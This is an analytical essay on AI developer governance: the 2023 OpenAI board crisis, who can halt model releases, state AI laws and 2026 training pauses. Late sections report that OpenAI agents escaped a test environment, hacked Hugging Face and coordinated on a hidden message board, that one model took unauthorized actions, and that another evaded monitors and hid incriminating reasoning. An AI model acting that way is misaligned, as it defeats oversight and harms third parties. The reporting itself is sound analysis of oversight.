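Extra votes do little to protect a board from an error in a briefing that every member relies on. The directors had stopped trusting Altman's version of events, but they replaced part of it with material from a single executive, Mira Murati, who had her own disagreements with him. In September 2022 she had given Altman a list of complaints about constantly changing priorities and "chaos and churn". She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). But Toner treated Murati's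 reports as support for her own worries about oversight.

Besides Murati's evidence, the directors had firsthand knowledge of the issues involving ChatGPT, the startup fund and the attempt to remove D'Angelo. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced concerns the board already held. The memo was therefore a reasonable basis for opening an inquiry, but a weaker one for reaching a decision without hearing from the other people involved.

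### Why they kept the plan secret

Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner gave a similar explanation in 2024.

Their fear was plausible. Altman had already tried to remove D'Angelo, and Toner's position was insecure after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever had once supported asking her to leave. If a supporter of Altman had replaced her, the board would have split three to three.

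Secrecy also ruled out most ways of checking the evidence. Suppose each person the directors consulted had a 10% chance of alerting Altman. After ten conversations, the chance that he had found out would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A risk of that size would explain why the directors did not interview many executives. An outside law firm bound by confidentiality would have been much less likely to leak, and it could at least have checked the documents and listed the claims that only one witness supported.

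The directors had no external deadline comparable to a launch window, though they had reason to fear that their majority would not last. That fear does not explain why they had no detailed public statement ready or why their chosen successor was not fully committed. In his deposition, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience in board matters.

### Five days in November

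On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They told her that evening. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati failed to see that the decision's legitimacy depended in large part on her own public support.

The directors told Altman on a video call at about noon on Friday that he was being removed. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The board's statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman, who lost his board seat but could have kept his job, resigned that day.

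Giving examples might have exposed Murati as a source or invited a lawsuit, but without them employees had to look elsewhere for an explanation. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff and telling them there had been "an evil coup". On Saturday Lightcap told employees that the decision had not been a response to malfeasance or to problems with the company's safety practices, the reasons most likely to have won staff over to the board's side.

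Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer is defensible for a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company, but it alarmed employees whose jobs and savings depended on that company.

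The four directors had also begun to disagree. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about it, while the others were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, but the disagreement suggests that the four had agreed to remove Altman without agreeing on what should follow.

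Negotiations over Altman's return continued through Sunday. In a series of 78 text messages with Murati, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was looking for a board arrangement everyone could accept, and that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had rejected one version. Murati, still interim chief executive, was now seeking Altman's return. The directors publicly stood by their decision and replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

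Early on Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and he offered jobs to OpenAI's employees. In a letter to the board, staff threatened to follow Altman unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 750 people eventually signed, with Murati's name first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning.

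Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into what had happened.

### Which pressure worked on whom

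Staff had several reasons to oppose the board, and no one can say exactly how much each mattered. The dismissal put the share sale at risk, many employees liked Altman, and the board had not explained itself. In their letter, staff complained about the process and the damage to the company's work. Money probably mattered to some signatories who did not mention it, but employees who cared only about the mission could also have objected to an unexplained dismissal.

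The protest probably grew larger because it was public. Hundreds of employees posted hearts or the same sentence of support on social media, so everyone could see how popular Altman was. Anyone who privately sympathized with the directors had no comparable way to find allies. Some people may have signed the employees' letter because refusing would have been conspicuous.

Microsoft's offer made threatening to leave less risky for employees. Without it, resigning might have meant giving up valuable shares and access to the computers they needed for their research. Microsoft had the computers and broad rights to OpenAI's technology, and Lightcap's estimate shows that people were working out what it would take to replace the shares. Still, signing a letter is easier than changing employers, and later reports suggested that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft. The threat was credible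 enough to influence the directors, but nobody knows how many people would have left.

Murati's position was less clear. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Toner replied that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and had shown no interest in telling her team that her own reports had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow but "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both criticisms may be right. The board needed someone the staff trusted to explain the decision publicly, and it acted before securing that explanation.

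Sutskever appears to have withdrawn his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, as he testified. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. His vested shares were worth about $4 billion, so a financial motive is possible. However, he said he was not worried that Saturday about losing them, and he had already put them at risk by voting to dismiss Altman.

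With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. After Sutskever reversed his position, the other three could still outvote him. They had to decide whether keeping Altman out was worth risking the loss of the company.

A simple model shows how the balance could change. Let s be the chance that most staff leave, G the gain from a lasting change of leadership if they stay, and H the harm if they go. Holding out is worthwhile if

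(1 − s)G > sH, or equivalently if s < G/(G + H).

Suppose the gain from holding out if staff stay, G, is 10 and the loss if they leave en masse, H, is 30. The directors should hold out only if the chance of a mass departure, s, is below 25%. At 10%, the expected value of holding out is 9 − 3 = 6. If the staff letter raises the chance to 50%, the expected value falls to 5 − 15 = −10. Microsoft's offer probably increased both s and H, because departing employees could have continued the same research at a company the nonprofit did not control. A director who thought OpenAI's collapse would do little harm to the mission would put H much lower and hold out longer, which fits Toner's reported remark to the executives.

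Toner also faced legal pressure. In an interview shortly after the crisis, she said the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, according to Fortune (2023). A company lawyer had reportedly warned that the directors might breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. The 2018 term sheet supports her view that she owed no duty to protect investors' returns. But she owed duties to the nonprofit, and the company was by far its most valuable asset.

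Of the four directors who removed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board after the settlement. The outgoing board thus kept one member who knew its reasons for removing Altman, and it also obtained an investigation, so his return was conditional. In court, Molo pressed Altman about his own conditions, which had included removing the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

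### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation and oversaw its work. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI reinstated him as a director.

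The review criticized the directors for dismissing Altman quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting him respond to their concerns. It also criticized them for failing to anticipate that the dismissal would destabilize the company. Sutskever later gave a largely similar account, describing the process as rushed.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Four of the six incidents on McCauley's list involve releases or safety reviews, but the two accounts are compatible if the directors distrusted what Altman told them about safety without believing that any particular product was dangerous. Unreliable information about safety reviews is still a safety problem for a board that must decide whether to stop a future product.

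OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. McCauley testified that she doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him as a director before and Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

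The trial did little to test the review. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. She barred the defence from presenting the review as an independent investigation by a prominent firm, because that would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She was ruling on what the jury should hear and did not find the review unsound.

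Witnesses remained divided over the dismissal. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour. Sutskever still criticized Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of AGI. He thought the directors had identified a real problem and handled it badly.

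Musk lost the verdict in May 2026 because he had filed his claims too late. No court decided whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him. Even a verdict on the substance might not have answered those questions, since the lawsuit was mainly about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

### Does this show that boards cannot stop AI companies?

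In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley called for government regulation of AI companies, arguing that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Their experience supports part of that claim. OpenAI's structure was unusually favourable on paper, with a controlling nonprofit, directors without shares and written warnings to investors, yet the directors' decision was reversed within a week.

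But the directors did not try to stop a model. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November, ten days before the vote. The board could have put it on hold until the deployment safety board confirmed in writing that its review was complete. It could also have required advance notice of every major release. Staff might have complained about such an order, but 750 of them would have been very unlikely to threaten to resign over it.

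The directors would probably answer that a hold depends on the chief executive carrying it out and reporting honestly. If they could not trust what Altman told them about past reviews, they might not have been able to trust him when he said a new one was complete. An outside evaluator reporting directly to the board could have reduced that problem. The directors would still have needed to agree on an evaluator while Altman and Brockman sat on the board, but the two men would have found it harder to oppose a request for a safety check than their own removal.

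The reversal is weak evidence about what a well-prepared board could do. Before announcing the dismissal, the directors could have commissioned a confidential legal review, written an account of the incidents for staff, obtained a firm commitment from their chosen successor, and decided what to say about the share sale. Telling Microsoft days in advance might have alerted Altman, but the directors could have prepared a fuller explanation to give Nadella as soon as the decision took effect.

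Better preparation would not have removed the underlying conflict. Employees would still have owned valuable shares, and Microsoft could still have hired them and continued their work. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them, around them". A company that depends so heavily on one partner gives that partner a say in any dispute the partner cares about, regardless of the company's bylaws. The same could happen with a halt long enough to threaten the company's survival.

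The episode shows that a board majority with the legal power to remove a popular chief executive may be unable to do so if staff can follow him to a well-funded competitor. Afterward, according to Fortune (2025), investors told Altman that they did not want the nonprofit board to be able to endanger their investment again. They had once accepted a warning that their money might be a donation, but they now had a reason to seek limits on the board's power before the next dispute.

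## Who has the power to stop a release at AI developers

After its November 2023 crisis, OpenAI assigned a small committee of directors to oversee releases. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made that committee's powers a condition of the company's restructuring in October 2025. Other developers rely on executives and internal councils, although at Anthropic an outside trust chooses most of the directors who supervise management.

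At the five developers below, managers or internal councils make the first decision about a release. The companies differ in who can overrule that decision and who can replace the people who made it.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides first | Who can overrule or replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release; the nonprofit can remove company directors |
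| Anthropic | Safety staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of which a trust chooses |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Internal councils and executives | Alphabet's board, which two founders can outvote as shareholders |
| Meta | Internal reviewers | Senior executives | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Staff assigned to particular risks | Management | Elon Musk, who controls its parent company |

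### From test result to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework addresses very large harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

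The decision runs in this order:

1. Before release, staff run automated tests and report on what the model can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for slower tests by human experts or outside evaluators.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on the safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections.
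4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the person it advises. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for that rule, since a group that could block a release by failing to meet would have an unintended veto. But a member who objects to a release may need the executive who wanted it to reappoint them a few months later. NASA's technical authorities, by contrast, report outside the programmes they judge.

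Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore cannot easily hide it from staff.

Management also controls the rules. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides on them, as he does on releases. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

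*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising its own safety framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so management could end the halt by writing the specification.

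OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and nobody could have specified good safeguards for Astra so far ahead. But people who write a limit when a valuable model is ready for release have a stake in where they set it. Medical researchers avoid this problem by fixing a trial's stopping boundaries before the first results arrive.

### What the attorneys general obtained

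OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board, and the committee's four members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). That September, after a 90-day review, it became an oversight body without Altman. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to The Decoder, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

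In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects while a separate company ran the business. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so OpenAI needed Delaware and California not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the original plan, counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained. The Delaware Department of Justice lists several that bear on a halt:

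- The committee stays with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all board and committee meetings there, and receives the information that company directors regularly receive.
- On safety and security, company directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity.
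- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.

The power to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because people can write thresholds only for the dangers they foresee. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that his committee's concerns included chatbots' effect on people's mental health, which is outside the framework's three fields. The power also prevents managers from overcoming the committee's objection merely by showing that a model passed its tests.

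According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements treat everything the committee does as a safety matter. The mission-only rule therefore covers any halt the committee orders, and a company director who resisted a halt in order to protect sales would breach a legal duty.

The attorneys general can enforce that duty, and the company's senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly. In principle, the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, which gives its members a reason to take warnings seriously. But a lawsuit would probably come too late to stop the release.

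### Weak points in OpenAI's committee

It is unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent to release a model. Not For Private Gain describes the committee as having "approval rights" over safety decisions. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that the committee has the final say on releases. Delaware's wording describes a power to intervene. The Preparedness Framework gives the board, not the committee, the power to reverse a decision. Critics said in November 2025 that a September 2024 document defining the committee's powers was still not public.

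Whether the committee must approve each release or can only intervene to stop one matters most when time is short. If its approval is required, a member who asks for another day delays the model; otherwise, the model goes out while members are still deciding.

The Foundation and the company also have nearly the same directors. In November 2025, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both boards. The Foundation's power to remove company directors is weak because most of the people who hold it would have to remove themselves or close colleagues. The mission-only rule reduces the conflict in safety decisions, since it applies to a director in either role. But a director who spends most meetings discussing growth may find it hard to ignore growth when deciding whether to halt a release.

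Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the 2023 board had considered as a director, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. By the Foundation's account, his arrival met the requirement for two separate directors about seven weeks before the deadline. If the other four members stayed, the committee then had five members and could not tie when everyone voted.

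Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes (66.7/74). If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so this power is more useful for pressuring directors than for taking control.

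The Foundation has its own financial reason to favour speed. It will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards release. The Foundation would spend its gains on charity, but directors could still persuade themselves that a faster release would pay for more good work.

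The committee has stronger formal rights to information than Boeing's directors had before the 737 MAX crashes. Senior management briefs it on safety tests for major releases, and the committee can demand reports. The Foundation also has access to the company's models and employees. But using these rights takes time, and Kolter also runs a university department. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff and expert advisers. Unless the committee hires its own staff, its members mainly see evidence that management has selected.

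*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. The committee would need to know which account was right, because a reorganization could interrupt the tests its briefings depend on.

Another gap concerns models that OpenAI has not released. The Delaware terms let the committee oversee development as well as deployment, but they mention halting only releases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least one other company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this the most significant test yet of the new arrangement and traced the problem to training two months earlier. The power to stop releases would not have prevented the incident by itself,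 but the committee could perhaps have ordered safeguards during training under its general power to require them.

Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the time Christiano joined, according to Сизов. In 2025 he also declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Some confidentiality is useful, since executives may speak more openly in private and a public dispute could reveal a security flaw. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a committee quietly wins changes or approves everything.

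Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His subjective estimate of the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI was 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. These figures cover the whole industry, so he would need a separate estimate for any particular release. He also thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. At least one board member has therefore publicly accepted the reasoning for a halt before having to vote on one.

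### Anthropic's officers, board and trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff sent their findings to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. After approving the safeguards, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board before going ahead.

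That rule gave Anthropic's directors the advance notice that OpenAI's board had lacked when ChatGPT came out. It did not require their consent, so the release would go ahead unless the board acted. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and Amodei are both co-founders of Anthropic. They understand the technology well but also have large financial stakes in the company.

Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to pause training if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan argued that stopping would not help anyone if rivals kept going.

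His argument is strong when a rival would soon build an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But if two developers are about level and both adopt Anthropic's rule, neither will think it is ahead, so both will continue, even if each would gladly have stopped had the other done so. The new condition also requires executives to make a second judgment, about competitors whose unreleased models they cannot see. Under the 2024 rules, the board had to approve changes to the policy, but the body that is supposed to protect Anthropic's public purpose only had to be consulted.

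That body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic announced it in 2023 as a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the first five and left in 2024 to work for the US government. The trustees choose their own successors and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The share of directors they could elect was to grow in stages to a majority within four years. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and directors chosen by the Trust became a majority.

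Critics have questioned whether the Trust has real power. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic had not said how large a majority was needed. The company described the provision as a safeguard in case the experimental structure went wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power.

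The trustees have now used their main power by appointing a majority of the directors, which answers part of this criticism. How much that majority would matter in a dispute depends on the directors they chose. Directors appointed by the Trust still have duties to shareholders as well as to the company's public purpose. OpenAI's company directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission in safety decisions.

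The Trust is also poorly suited to stopping the release of a particular model. If the trustees learned of a danger two days before a release, they could try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they would have to replace directors, and the new board would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing directors over a few months is a realistic way to change a company's attitude to risk, but doing it over a weekend would look much like the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023.

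### Founder control at Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that comes close to a dangerous capability sets off an alert, and staff prepare a response plan. Bodies such as the AGI Safety Council then review and approve the plan. Council members can come from research, security and law, but they presumably answer to the same executives who want the product. The framework gives Alphabet's directors no specific role in a release.

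In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had sought more independence by negotiating with Google for years over a separate legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders therefore cannot replace the directors if both founders object.

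Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, says the company would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" risk level if it could not reduce the danger. Senior executives make that judgment after an internal review. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair of the board, and his shares carry a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who ordered a halt against his wishes.

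Elon Musk has similar power over xAI, which makes the Grok models. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and he controls most of SpaceX's votes. In a risk framework published in August 2025, xAI said it intended to make named employees responsible for particular risks. These employees can raise an alarm but need Musk or his managers to act on it. xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation before it published the framework.

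A controlling founder can make a halt last more easily than a divided board can. If Zuckerberg or Musk decided to stop a model, neither investors nor directors could easily reverse the decision. Staff could still leave, but they would have no ousted leader to restore, because the leader would have ordered the halt. The danger is that nobody inside the company can stop a founder who wants to proceed.

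### Outside assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, two developers let outside researchers observe their safety work from the inside. Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

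Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two groups are more alike in access than in power, because METR's staff can only report what they find, while bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with assessors from four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A delay may be justified while engineers fix a security hole. But if assessors agreed to wait four weeks and the model came out in two, the public would learn of the problem only after the release.

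Assessors can still affect a decision before they publish. They may notice that staff reran a failed test until the model passed, or that a summary left out an objection. Those findings would help a board that relies on management's briefings, provided the assessors can take them straight to directors in time. A remaining weakness is that AI developers choose their own assessors, as the Gujarat factories did before the auditing experiment, and have a say in what the assessors may examine.

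### What the law requires of boards

None of the three main American state AI laws requires a developer's board to be able to halt a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company chooses that governance and could comply by stating that its chief executive makes every decision.

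SB 53 helps inform officers and directors by requiring large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and to share those reports with them at least once a quarter. Quarterly reports would have been too slow for most of the urgent decisions described so far, but they could reveal a problem that had been building for months.

The law can also turn a voluntary promise into an obligation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and it bars deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Under that framework, the chief executive decides and the board may reverse the decision. The Safety and Security Committee receives major changes to the governance framework "for oversight", which is a weaker role than approving them. For Europe, the directors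 of an Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks, so a second board has a formal role.

California law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its published promises. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that small would rarely be enough to change a decision about a valuable model, though publicity or a wider investigation might be.

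New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties to publish a framework, with only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger in that it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition, which would at least have given directors a legal reason to demand a halt.

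An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover that a company had bypassed its own safety process or failed to brief its directors. Because the audits are annual, the model could have been in public use for months by then.

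## How AI developers have paused training and withheld models

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly paused training or withheld models. They did so under pressure from the US government in two cases and by their own choice in the others.

| Began (2026) | What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Public release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Skill at attacking software | No end date |
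| 12 June | Anthropic's two most advanced models | Government order | 19 days |
| Mid-2026 | Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Government request | Unclear |
| July | OpenAI research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face | Varied by run |
| Summer | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models | The same break-in | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
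| Summer | Training of unreleased Anthropic models | Two security incidents | Several weeks |
| 7 August | Work on OpenAI's Astra that lacked strict security | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | Until the work met the new standard |
| Late September | Training of OpenAI's latest models | Agents exceeding their instructions | Unclear |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor safety test results | Successor released after seven weeks |

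### Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The selected organizations, which included large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, were to use the model for defence.

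Anthropic's management imposed the restriction even though the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it, according to the model's system card (its published safety report). No public account appears to attribute the decision to Anthropic's board or to the trust that elects most of its directors.

Instead of releasing a model to everyone or cancelling it, a developer can release it only to selected users. Suppose a full release would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 20, for a net value of −10. If a restricted release would bring a benefit of 3 and an expected harm of 1, its net value would be 2, which is better than a full release or the 0 from cancelling. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI and Google also reserve their most cyber-capable systems for vetted users.

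### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked four services as well as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had cooperated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

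OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could resume. Because everything in the category had stopped, anyone who wanted to restart work had to justify it.

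OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, and may learn to cheat if cheating is rewarded. During the pause, engineers strengthened the barriers around the training environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended monitoring.

The company kept its largest planned run stopped for longer while staff used smaller runs to check how the model behaved. It wrote new safety and security requirements during the halt and restarted the large run on 28 August, once they were in place.

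OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Work on customer products continued throughout.

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. On 14 August, it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if staff followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It disclosed the training pause about two weeks later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links that pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions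 during a British government cybersecurity test.

### Astra reaches the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Astra model, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, set off the only halt that clearly followed a capability threshold written in advance. Under that threshold, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

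On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, declared the safeguards good enough for release, so it never publicly described the model as both Critical and unready. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Selected organizations received it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its strongest cyber abilities.

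The published case for release rested mainly on OpenAI's own tests. In one, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

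Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not failing in tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

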